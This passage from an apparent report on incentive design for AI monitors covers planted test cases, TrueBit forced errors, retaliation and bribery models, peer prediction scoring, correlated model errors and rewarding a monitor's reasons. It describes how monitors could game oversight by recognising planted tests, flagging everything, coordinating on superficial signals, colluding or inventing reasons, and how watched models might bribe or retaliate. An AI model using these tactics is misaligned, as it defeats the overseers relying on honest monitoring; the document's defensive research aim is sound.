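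The evidence that planted targets help is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven possible remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues explain that searchers use the bursts to judge how common targets are. If so, the bursts mainly make searchers more willing to answer "present", much as planting only harmful cases would. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

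Money can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned more than common ones, but how often a target appeared had a larger effect on performance.

Airports use planted cases routinely. According to Rahman, the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on screeners' displays and sends testers through with hidden weapons. Routine use doesn't show how many real threats the practice helps screeners catch. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are scarce, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and answer "absent" sooner.

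These findings apply most directly to the people who audit an AI monitor. In the running example, an auditor of unflagged cases would find harm in only about one in 440, a lower rate than in most of these experiments. A language model that judges each case in a fresh context doesn't remember the harmless cases before it, so rarity could affect it only through training.

### Forced errors in paid verification

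TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations on the Ethereum blockchain, plants wrong answers to give people a reason to check for them. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) argue that paying people just for checking computations would give them no reason to check properly. A reward for finding errors would attract checkers only if they expected errors to exist. TrueBit therefore forces the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, and pays a jackpot to whoever reports it.

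The party doing the computation first commits to both a right and a wrong answer. A random number then determines which one it must submit, and checkers can't learn that number until they have decided whether to challenge the answer. Since a checker finds a forced error in only one task in a thousand, the jackpot for finding one must be worth at least 1,000 times the cost of checking a task.

A checker who challenged every answer would win every jackpot, so TrueBit also requires a deposit, which the checker loses after a mistaken challenge. Ordinary, correct tasks therefore serve the same purpose as planted harmless cases. To stop one checker from claiming a jackpot under many names, TrueBit shrinks the total payout when several names report the same error, so three names together would earn three-quarters of what one earns alone.

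Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that TrueBit's verification fees would be five to 50 times the cost of the computation itself. TrueBit also depends on being able to settle disputes with little computation. The two sides narrow their disagreement to one small step, which the Ethereum network repeats. A dispute about whether an AI agent's conduct was harmful usually has no such step. For settings without a trusted judge, Zhao and colleagues combine planted cases with payments that depend on agreement among checkers.

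*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar scheme for AI training. The people who verify that a model's training really took place earn money for finding planted items, so that they keep checking even when nobody cheats.

### When the monitor can recognise a test

Planted cases work only if the monitor can't easily pick them out. In the mixed example above, the monitor earned 260 units by honestly reading all 100 cases. If a superficial sign revealed the two planted cases, it could read just those and earn 358. Even a sign that ruled out only half of the real cases would raise its earnings to 309. A larger reward doesn't remove this advantage, because the monitor collects the reward whether or not it reads every case, and skipping some saves effort.

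*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) notes that if only computers belonging to a blockchain network's own foundation made deliberate mistakes, checkers might check only the work of those computers. It suggests instead hiding rewards inside correct work, where only a proper search would find them. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language models that run on other people's computers, sends its tests through the same interface and in the same format as ordinary requests, so that the people running the models can't make an effort only when they are being tested.

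A planted session can easily match the format of a real one, but it may still be shorter, use invented company names or contain a more blatant offence. The operator should prepare harmful and harmless plants in the same way, or the monitor may learn to flag anything that looks artificial. The operator also has to spread plants across every kind of traffic, since the monitor has no incentive to read a kind that never contains one. If the operator instructs a model to misbehave to create a planted case, it has to remove that instruction from the record the monitor reads.

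### Retaliation against the monitor

A monitor that finds harm may still not report it if reporting could lead to punishment. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a corrupt official who can see whether he is investigated but not whether the monitor reported him, so he threatens to punish the monitor if an investigation follows.

In one of their illustrations, the official gains a payoff of 5 from corruption, loses 10 if investigated, and loses 20 for each unit of harm he inflicts on the monitor. The monitor gains 4 from an investigation she prompted and 1 from an investigation of a corrupt official she didn't report.

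Suppose the authorities investigate after every report and never otherwise. The official threatens to inflict slightly more than 4 units of harm after any investigation. If the monitor reported, she would lose more than she gained, so she stays silent. No investigation follows, the official never has to carry out his threat, and he keeps his 5 units.

Now suppose the authorities investigate after only half of all reports, but also investigate 5.2% of officials whom nobody reported. The official can still silence the monitor by threatening about 4.3 units of harm, but in 5.2% of cases he is investigated anyway and has to carry out the threat. He then loses 87 units from retaliating and 10 from the investigation. Over all cases, that averages 5, which cancels his gain from corruption. If he makes no threat, the monitor reports him and he has a 50% chance of losing 10, which also averages 5,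 so he no longer profits from corruption either way.

Investigating every report while keeping the random rate at 5.2% would undo this. An investigation would then be stronger evidence that the monitor had talked, so a smaller threat would silence her. The average cost to the official would fall to 4.8 units, and corruption would be worthwhile for the official again. The authorities could safely follow up every report if they raised the random rate to about 5.4%. In this example, the random investigations matter most, and they protect the monitor by letting her plausibly deny having reported.

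Those investigations can also harm honest officials, although the simple model assumes they don't. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that, with this harm included, more random investigations can increase corruption by making honesty less rewarding. Protecting reporters can also help malicious monitors who want to harm honest officials. A drop in reports may mean either less corruption or more intimidation. They advise investigating unpredictably enough that monitors start to complain, then increasing both rates of investigation in the same proportion.

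A watched model can retaliate against an AI monitor only if the model can affect the monitor's reward or future use. This could happen where models grade one another's work. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a similar case among people, in which 99.1% of eBay feedback was positive when buyers and sellers could retaliate against bad ratings.

### Bribes and random pay

The watched party can also offer the monitor a share of the gains. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies a criminal who can bribe an inspector to destroy evidence. The employer sometimes discovers a false report and then dismisses the inspector, who loses the wage.

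Suppose the crime is worth 50 units, prosecution would cost the criminal 100, and the employer discovers a quarter of false reports. An inspector paid 200 risks an average loss of 50 by lying, so a successful bribe would have to exceed everything the crime is worth. A fixed wage therefore has to be 200 to prevent the crime. (Wages here mean pay above what the inspector could earn elsewhere.)

Now suppose the employer secretly pays half of the inspectors 200 and the other half nothing extra. The criminal can offer slightly more than 50, which every inspector would accept, but this uses up his whole gain. Or he can offer a tiny bribe, which only the low-paid half would accept, but he then has a 50% chance of a penalty of 100, which also cancels the gain. The average wage is only 100. With the best spread of wages between 0 and 200, the average falls to about 61.

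The saving depends on the criminal not knowing what a particular inspector earns, and on inspectors being unable to prove it to him. He may also not know how much each inspector dislikes taking bribes. Ortner and Chassang show that, depending on how this reluctance varies, random pay can make bribery cheaper. An operator of AI monitors could try something similar by training several with different penalties for misses and assigning one to each case at random, without revealing which. The watched model would then have to satisfy the strictest monitor or risk being assigned to it.

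Adding a second monitor to watch the first doesn't necessarily prevent bribery. In Strulovici (2021), *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, each monitor investigates the previous one, and any two neighbours can make a secret deal. If a monitor would gain 10 units by exposing a neighbour who would lose 30, both are better off if the neighbour pays 20 for silence. To prevent this, the reward for exposure has to be at least as large as the punishment. But a large reward also encourages false accusations, which the next monitor must be able to punish even more heavily. Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail and nobody has an ethical motive to be honest, truthful monitoring requires rewards that grow without limit along the chain. This gives operators a reason to end the chain early with a check that the monitors can't influence.

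### A weak monitor of unknown bias

A monitor may also have its own aims, and an operator may want it to do more than raise flags. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026) studies a weak monitor that decides what a stronger model may do or what reward the model gets for doing it.

In their example, the best action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the stronger model can see it. That model prefers an action higher than the best one by a fixed amount, called its bias. The monitor also has a bias, and a negative bias means preferring a lower action. The monitor can see the stronger model's bias, perhaps by reading its chain of thought. The human's loss is the squared difference between the action taken and the best one.

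The human can give the monitor one of three powers. It can approve the stronger model or replace its action with a default of 0.5. It can choose which actions to permit, such as anything up to 0.9. Or it can write the stronger model's reward schedule. For a monitor with a bias of 0.1, their formulas give the human these average losses:

| The monitor's power | Stronger model has no bias | Stronger model has a bias of 0.3 |
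|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Write the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that writes the rewards can completely cancel the stronger model's bias, but it adds its own. This is worthwhile if the stronger model is often badly biased, but not if it rarely is. In this example, the human should let the monitor only approve or reject if the chance of a biased model is below about 9%, let it choose permissions if the chance is between 9% and 12%, and let it write rewards if the chance is higher. Approval can also go wrong in a way the human would notice. With a bias of 0.3, the human's loss would be 0.083 from rejection and 0.090 from approval, but the monitor approves because the stronger model's bias is in the same direction as its own.

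Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of reward schedules that gives the human the best action every time, whatever the monitor's bias, as long as the human knows an upper limit on that bias. Each schedule cancels one possible bias in the stronger model, so the monitor effectively reports that bias by choosing a schedule. Each schedule also includes two actions far outside the normal range, with rewards set so that the stronger model takes one of them only if the monitor chose the wrong schedule.

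Suppose the extremes are −0.8 and 1.8, the stronger model's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. If the monitor reported a bias of 0.2, the stronger model would be left with exactly the monitor's own bias, but it would then choose 1.8 whenever the best action was above 0.9. The monitor's average loss would be 0.056, compared with 0.010 for an honest report. The monitor therefore does best by reporting honestly, and the stronger model then takes the human's preferred action.

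The result assumes that the monitor sees the stronger model's bias exactly and without effort, so it doesn't address how to keep the monitor attentive. It also assumes that both models reliably pursue preferences of a known kind, that the human can commit to the menu and set rewards freely, and that the interaction happens only once. The extreme actions have to be available and bad enough to deter the monitor, which also makes honest mistakes harmful. If a truthful monitor misjudged the stronger model's bias by just 0.05, the stronger model would take an extreme action 5% of the time. The human's average loss would rise from zero to 0.036, more than three times the loss from letting an accurate but biased monitor write the rewards.

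## Scoring monitors against one another without known answers

Audits and planted cases only work if someone knows the right answer. For most cases nobody does, but an operator can still give the same case to two monitors and compare their verdicts. Peer prediction is a family of rules that reward each reporter based on how its reports relate to those of others. Economists and computer scientists developed these rules for settings such as product reviews and student grading, where checking every report is impractical or impossible.

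### Why agreement is a bad reward

Suppose two monitors each earn one point when their verdicts match and nothing when they differ. Both have the error rates of the running example, and their errors are independent. If they read every case and report honestly, they agree on 82% of cases, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If both flag everything without reading it, they agree on 100% and earn the highest possible score.

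Two monitors that pass every case also get the maximum score, and at a 2% base rate honest monitors would drift toward doing so. Most suspicious cases are harmless, and an honest monitor usually passes those, so when one monitor sees a suspicious case, the chance that its honest peer flags it too is only 22%. Passing the case therefore gives a 78% chance of a match. If heavy penalties for misses have already made both monitors flag more than half of the harmless cases and most of the harmful ones, flagging gives the better chance of a match on every case, and the reward for agreement pushes both monitors to flag everything.

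Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium if neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both monitors flagging everything is an uninformative equilibrium, because their verdicts don't depend on the cases. AI monitors can settle into an equilibrium during training without communicating or intending to collude.

Gao and colleagues point out that every peer prediction rule has uninformative equilibria, because if one reporter ignores the case, the other gains nothing by reading it. A designer can at best reward these equilibria less than honest reporting. In some experiments, people reported truthfully, but in another they settled on an uninformative equilibrium.

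### Paying a report for what it predicts

In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed scoring each report by how well it predicts a peer's report, instead of by whether the two match. In the running example, the operator first works out that the second monitor flags 22.4% of the cases that the first monitor flags and 10.2% of the cases that the first monitor passes. For each verdict from the first monitor, the operator then uses the corresponding rate as a forecast of the second monitor's verdict and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

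With the Brier score, a monitor's average penalty on a suspicious case is 0.174 if it flags the case and 0.189 if it passes it. On an ordinary case, the penalty is 0.106 for a flag and 0.091 for a pass. Reporting honestly is now the best choice in both situations, as long as the peer does the same. Flagging a suspicious case can have a lower penalty than passing it, even though the peer will probably pass it, because the flag leads to a more accurate forecast.

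One weakness of the rule is that both monitors can lower their penalties by passing everything. The forecast is then always 10.2% and the peer never flags, so the average penalty is 0.010, compared with 0.101 for honest reporting. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) note in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that, more generally, at least one kind of constant report can score better than truthful reporting.

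The operator also has to know the prior, which is how often each combination of verdicts occurs among honest monitors. If it estimates the prior from a balanced test set, the forecasts become 82% after a flag and 18% after a pass. In real traffic the correct figure for a suspicious case is still 22.4%, which is much closer to 18%, so the monitor scores best by passing every case. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods that don't require a known prior. One asks each reporter to predict what the others will say, as in Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum. The other uses many similar cases to estimate how the reports are related.

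### Agreement beyond what unrelated cases would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh take the second approach. They had in mind workers who check images for objectionable content and can save effort by declaring every image clean. Under their rule, two monitors judge one shared case, and each also judges a case that the other doesn't see. A monitor scores one point if the two verdicts on the shared case match, and loses one point if the verdicts on the two unshared cases match. This penalty cancels the points that monitors would earn by agreeing without looking at the cases.

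For the running example, the average scores are:

| What both monitors do | Agreement on the shared case | Agreement on unrelated cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag 30% at random | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Report honestly, 2% of cases harmful | 0.82 | 0.795 | 0.025 |
| Report honestly, 50% of cases harmful | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

The honest score follows from the base rate *b*, the hit rate *h* and the false alarm rate *f*. If a monitor flags a share *s* of all cases, two of its verdicts on unrelated cases match with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)². On a shared harmful case they match with probability *h*² + (1 − *h*)², and on a shared harmless one with probability *f*² + (1 − *f*)². Averaging over the two kinds of case and subtracting leaves:

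score = 2 × (*b**h*² + (1 − *b*)*f*² − *s*²) = 2 × *b* × (1 − *b*) × (*h* − *f*)²

(Dasgupta and Ghosh give half this amount, because their proof drops a factor of two between one line and the next. Their conclusions don't depend on it.)

The last factor is zero for a monitor that flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, so only informative flags earn points. But the factor *b* × (1 − *b*) shrinks as harm becomes rare. At a 2% base rate, the honest score is about one thirteenth of its value at a 50% base rate. If reading a case costs one unit, each point must be worth at least 40 units to make reading worthwhile, compared with about three at a 50% base rate.

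Multiplying the rewards restores the incentive on average but does not make the score more precise. Most of a monitor's score on any one case is luck. If every comparison uses fresh cases, a monitor needs about 16 comparisons on balanced data before its expected score is two standard errors above zero, and about 2,000 at a 2% base rate.

The rule also sets a flagging threshold that the operator didn't choose. Against an honest peer, flagging a case scores better than passing it whenever the peer is more likely to flag this case than an average one, which happens exactly when the case is more likely than average to be harmful. The threshold is therefore the base rate, 2%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 49. An operator whose real ratio is 20 would want a threshold of 4.8% and could get it by deducting about 0.044 points from the monitor's score for each flag.

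Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium under their rule and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Two monitors that both reverse every verdict would get the same reward, though a few audits would expose them. They also prove that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each case has any chance of going to a trusted reporter who is right more than half the time, even if nobody knows which reporter that is. The proofs assume that the reporters can't collude, that their errors are independent given the correct answer, and that all the cases look alike before anyone reads them.

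### Rules based on mutual information

Verdicts may have more than two values, such as "harmless", "careless" and "malicious". *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several rules that cover this case. One of them, correlated agreement, first estimates which pairs of reports occur together more often than chance, then rewards those pairs. Two monitors can therefore earn credit when one reports "careless" and the other "malicious", if that pair occurs more often than chance. When the only verdicts are "flag" and "pass", the score is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

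A broader family pays for mutual information, which measures how much one monitor's reports reduce uncertainty about the other's. If *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share of cases on which the first monitor reports *x* and the second reports *y*, the best-known version is:

mutual information = sum over all *x* and *y* of *P*(*x*, *y*) × log( *P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*)) )

The ratio inside the logarithm is one for unrelated reports, so constant and random flags again score zero. A theorem called the data processing inequality shows that a monitor cannot increase its mutual information with its peer by discarding, scrambling or relabeling what it observed, so no such manipulation beats an honest report.

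Another method in the family arranges the four shares *P*(*x*, *y*) in a two-by-two table and takes its determinant, which is the share of cases both monitors flag times the share both pass, minus the product of the two shares where they disagree. It does this separately for each half of the cases and multiplies the results. In theory this needs few cases, but Xu and colleagues found it too noisy to perform well in simulation.

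Rarity affects these rules even more strongly:

| Rule | Honest score, 2% harmful | Honest score, 50% harmful | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared minus unrelated agreement | 0.025 | 0.32 | 13 times |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.009 | 0.32 | 35 times |
| Determinant, two halves multiplied | 0.00016 | 0.026 | 163 times |

An operator could raise the base rate by planting harmful cases, but it would already know those cases are harmful and could use them to score the monitors directly.

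### The case for checking a few answers instead

Gao and colleagues base their objection to peer prediction on that alternative. They argue that reporters usually have more information than the one observation the designer wants. For example, a student who grades essays can notice the length and the spelling at a glance. These features may have little to do with the quality of the argument, but every grader sees them, so graders can agree on them without reading the essays.

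Suppose two monitors flag every case with an odd case number. They always agree on a shared case and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.5 points, 20 times the score for honest reports. Case numbers are easy to hide, but the monitors could coordinate just as well on the length of a transcript or the presence of a particular command.

Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on reports can avoid this in general, unless the designer knows in advance how the honest reports should be distributed. If a low-effort observation produces the same statistical pattern across reporters as a careful one, the rule must reward both equally. Every reporter is then better off using the low-effort observation.

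The alternative is to check a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator and give the rest a constant reward. Gao and colleagues show that replacing the constant reward with peer scores doesn't reduce the checking needed. Making honesty the most rewarding equilibrium then takes at least as many checks as the simpler scheme needs to make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other reporters do.

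Paying peer scores on unaudited cases can greatly increase the amount of auditing needed. Suppose reading a case costs one unit and each point is worth 6,400 units. Auditors check a random sample, and the operator scores the monitor's agreement with them as it would score agreement with a peer. Because the auditors make no mistakes, an honest monitor averages 0.031 points on an audited case, while one that flags odd numbers averages zero. If the operator pays a constant amount for the other cases, auditing 0.5% of the traffic is just enough to make reading worthwhile, and this is the 500 audits a day the operator can afford. If the other cases earn peer scores at the same rate, the operator has to audit about 94% of the traffic before honesty pays better than flagging odd numbers. Raising the value of a point doesn't help, because it also increases the reward for flagging odd numbers.

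The proof assumes that the observation reporters can make without effort is identical for all of them and unrelated to the truth. It also assumes that reporters apply one strategy to all cases, that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what they report, and that the operator wants to minimise checks and doesn't mind how large the rewards are. The assumption about reward size suits AI monitors better than people, since points in a training run aren't money, although a few enormous rewards make training unstable. Gao and colleagues report that the simple scheme worked well for student grading over three years of a large class.

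Xu and colleagues reply that the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, because it applies only to rules under which the low-effort equilibrium already pays better than honest reporting when reading takes no effort and no reports are checked. Gao and colleagues also fix the size of the payments and add them up case by case, while a tournament that pays reporters by rank can motivate effort for less money.

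Xu and colleagues measure the value of peer prediction by the share of cases an operator would have to check to motivate the same effort. They simulated 50 workers who each judged 50 tasks with four possible answers. At a moderate level of effort, correlated agreement and two mutual information rules were equivalent to checking slightly less than half the tasks, while simple agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60%. Simple agreement is easy to exploit, but it could do so well here because the simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort saw independent random noise, so they had no low-effort signal to agree on. The four answers were also roughly equally common, unlike harmful and harmless cases. Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort signals could still be grounds for a strong criticism, because many real settings have them.

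An operator that knows which shortcut the monitors might use can reduce the problem without checking everything, by comparing cases that share the same signal. If it draws the unrelated cases only from odd-numbered ones, two monitors that flag every odd number agree on all of those too, and their score returns to zero. Lu and colleagues use the same idea for written reviews of scientific papers. They reward a review for how much better it predicts another review than the paper's abstract does, so repeating the abstract earns little. On reviews from a machine learning conference, human reviews scored higher than reviews by GPT-4, which scored higher than reviews by GPT-3.5. However, an operator can only remove the shortcuts it has thought of.

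Gao and colleagues describe another option, a hierarchy proposed by de Alfaro and others in which trusted evaluators check only the top layer of graders, and each lower layer earns its reward by comparison with the layer above. The top layer has to be honest to match the evaluators, the second layer has to be honest to match the top one, and so on down. This makes honesty the only equilibrium while requiring few checks, provided every grader knows which layer it is in.

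### Training language models with peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer in view. The participant whose answer the expert reads is the source, and the one whose answer it tries to predict is the target. The source's score is:

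score = log(probability of the target's answer, given the source's answer) − log(probability of the target's answer)

If reading the source raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the source's score is log 4, or about 1.39. If reading it lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.69. The algorithm repeats this for every combination of source, target and expert and adds up the scores. The expert doesn't have to judge which answer is right. In the experiments, the researchers gave the expert three earlier questions with the answers of two students called Alice and Bob, then a new question with Alice's answer, and measured the probability it gave to Bob's actual answer.

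The average score of an honest source is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem follows from this and extends an earlier result from three participants to any number. If all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are distributed, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The second theorem replaces shared beliefs with the assumption that each model's beliefs come from a common population and differ only within some limit. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very probably an approximate equilibrium, in which a model could gain only a little by deviating. A model gains less from a lie designed to fool one particular expert when many different experts do the scoring.

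For the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore it without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them told to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. A model with only 135 million parameters served as the expert. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on pairs chosen by a model that graded the answers directly, even when that model had seven billion parameters. However, three of the four copies were honest, so an answer that resembled the majority's was usually truthful.

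Qiu and colleagues next compared peer prediction with direct judging. Honest and deceptive versions of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters answered questions, and experts or judges with between 0.135 and 7 billion parameters scored them. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the models answering were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone relies more on witnesses, so a misleading witness does more damage and loses more points.

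The detailed results are less regular than this trend suggests. When the participants had seven billion parameters, an expert with 0.5 billion ranked the honest answer above the deceptive one on 80% of questions, but an expert with three billion did so on only 44%, worse than chance. In a separate test of whether scores track correct answers, the 0.5-billion expert had a correlation of 0.19, while the seven-billion expert had −0.16, so it tended to reward wrong answers. A seven-billion judge reached 0.24, the highest of all. Peer prediction therefore looks most useful when no judge of comparable strength is available. It did well in mathematics and physics, but its scores had almost no relationship with accuracy in the humanities.

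The scores also depend on how many participants are honest. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert was more robust, although the results were mixed when three of the four deceived. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the main comparison with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback, rather than through a prompt.

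These experiments test whether a model answers questions truthfully, not whether it flags misbehaviour correctly. The answers typically ran to hundreds of words, which gives the expert far more information than a flag, which is a single yes or no. Under the same formula, two honest monitors in the running example would average a score of only 0.006, because when most cases are harmless, one verdict gives very little information about another.

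### When monitors share their mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that two honest monitors agree more than chance only because both respond to real harm. But models trained on overlapping data, or on one another's output, may also be wrong about the same cases. With ρ again for the correlation between two monitors' errors within each kind of case, Dasgupta and Ghosh's score becomes:

score = 2 × *b* × (1 − *b*) × (*h* − *f*)² + 2ρ × (*b* × *h* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*) × *f* × (1 − *f*))

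The second term pays the monitors for making the same mistakes. In the running example it equals 0.18ρ, whatever the base rate. The first term shrinks when harm is rare and the second doesn't:

| Error correlation | Score, 2% harmful | Score, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.320 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.356 |
| 0.39 | 0.095 | 0.390 |
| One monitor becomes perfect, its peer doesn't | 0.031 | 0.400 |

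When monitors' mistakes have a correlation of 0.39 and 2% of cases are harmful, shared mistakes account for about three-quarters of a monitor's score. If the monitor stopped making mistakes, its score would fall by two-thirds, from 0.095 to 0.031. If half the cases were harmful, its score would rise slightly instead. When harm is rare, a correlation of just 0.04 is enough to stop a monitor from raising its score by eliminating its mistakes.

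Mutual information rules have the same flaw, since they also reward dependence between reports, whatever its cause. The two monitors that flag odd case numbers are an extreme example, because their reports always match but are unrelated to the correct answers.

Measured correlations between language models' errors are much higher than 0.04. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39. Nine judges with that correlation carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time,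 about as often as the best single judge. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the counted errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on other kinds of question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models in that study scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98% of the questions.

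Using models from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design share more errors, but so do more accurate models, even when they have neither in common. Peer scoring could therefore become less reliable as monitors improve. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. How often two models are wrong together also depends on each model's own error rate. A change of about one percentage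 point is small compared with the range across individual pairs, which accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false statements together.

None of these studies measured flags on AI agents' behaviour, where the correlation could be higher or lower. If the correlation were 0.39 in the running example, about 90 of the day's 2,000 harmful cases would get past both monitors, compared with 20 if their errors were independent.

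Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared mistakes without known answers. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about the same one. An operator could likewise ask two monitors, in separate runs, whether an agent exceeded its permissions and whether it stayed within them. This gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes, because it can't detect when both monitors consistently give the same wrong answer. Monitors trained to be consistent would make nearly all their shared mistakes this way.

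An operator could also use audits to estimate the error correlation and subtract the second term from the score, but the estimate would have to be very accurate. An error of 0.05 in the correlation shifts the score by 0.009, which is more than a third of an honest monitor's score at a 2% base rate. The operator could use the audits needed for a better estimate to score the monitors directly. Peer scores are safer as a warning than as a training reward. If a monitor starts flagging everything, its score against every peer falls to zero, which shows the operator which monitor to audit next.

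## Rewarding the evidence behind a flag

Audits, planted cases and peer scores can reward a monitor for flagging the right cases. The monitor often gives a reason for its flag, but if the reward depends only on the verdict, it gets the same reward whether that reason is true or invented.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Suppose an agent copies customer records to an outside server. The monitor flags the session, but the reason it gives is that the agent deleted a log file, which never happened. The flag still counts as a hit and earns the full reward. An auditor finds the log file intact and closes the case, so the leak continues. Training on verdicts alone can't discourage this, because a hit earns the same reward whether its reason is true or invented. *AutoMonitor-Bench* suggested that requiring reasons without checking them may even add false alarms.

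Research on mathematical proofs gives some idea of how often a correct flag rests on flawed reasons. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already annotated. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when its reasons were graded too. A correct rejection earned 1 point if its reasons matched everything the experts had found, 0.75 if they identified the main error but were otherwise imperfect, and 0.5 if they matched poorly. The average correct rejection therefore earned about 0.75 points, so many had incomplete or partly wrong reasons.

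### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards reasons

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to reward a verifier of mathematical proofs for its reasons as well as its verdicts. A verifier trained only on verdicts can be rewarded for a correct verdict even when its reasons are wrong, and so can a monitor that looks for misbehaviour.

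Experts first graded a set of machine-written proofs. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier reads a proof, lists any issues and predicts the grade. Its basic reward is:

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − true score|

For a proof with a true score of 0, predicting 0 earns 1 point, predicting 0.5 earns half a point, and predicting 1 earns nothing. The verifier could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing issues that didn't exist.

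To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a second model, which will be called the checker here, to predict those grades. The checker judges whether the stated issues exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became a product:

reward = format reward × score reward × checker's rating

The format reward is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. For a correctly formatted response to a fatally flawed proof, the checker's written instructions imply these rewards:

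| Verifier's response | Score reward | Checker's rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0, names a real fatal issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0, names a real issue and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0, names only invented issues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores it 0, names no issue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 1, names no issue | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The verifier now earns less for inventing a reason than for giving none. The last row shows why the score reward is still necessary. The instructions tell the checker to accept any analysis that finds no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, so only the score reward penalises the verifier for missing errors.

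On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the same checker that supplied the reward, so some of the rise could come from analyses that the checker rates higher but that are no more accurate. Only new expert ratings could show how much.

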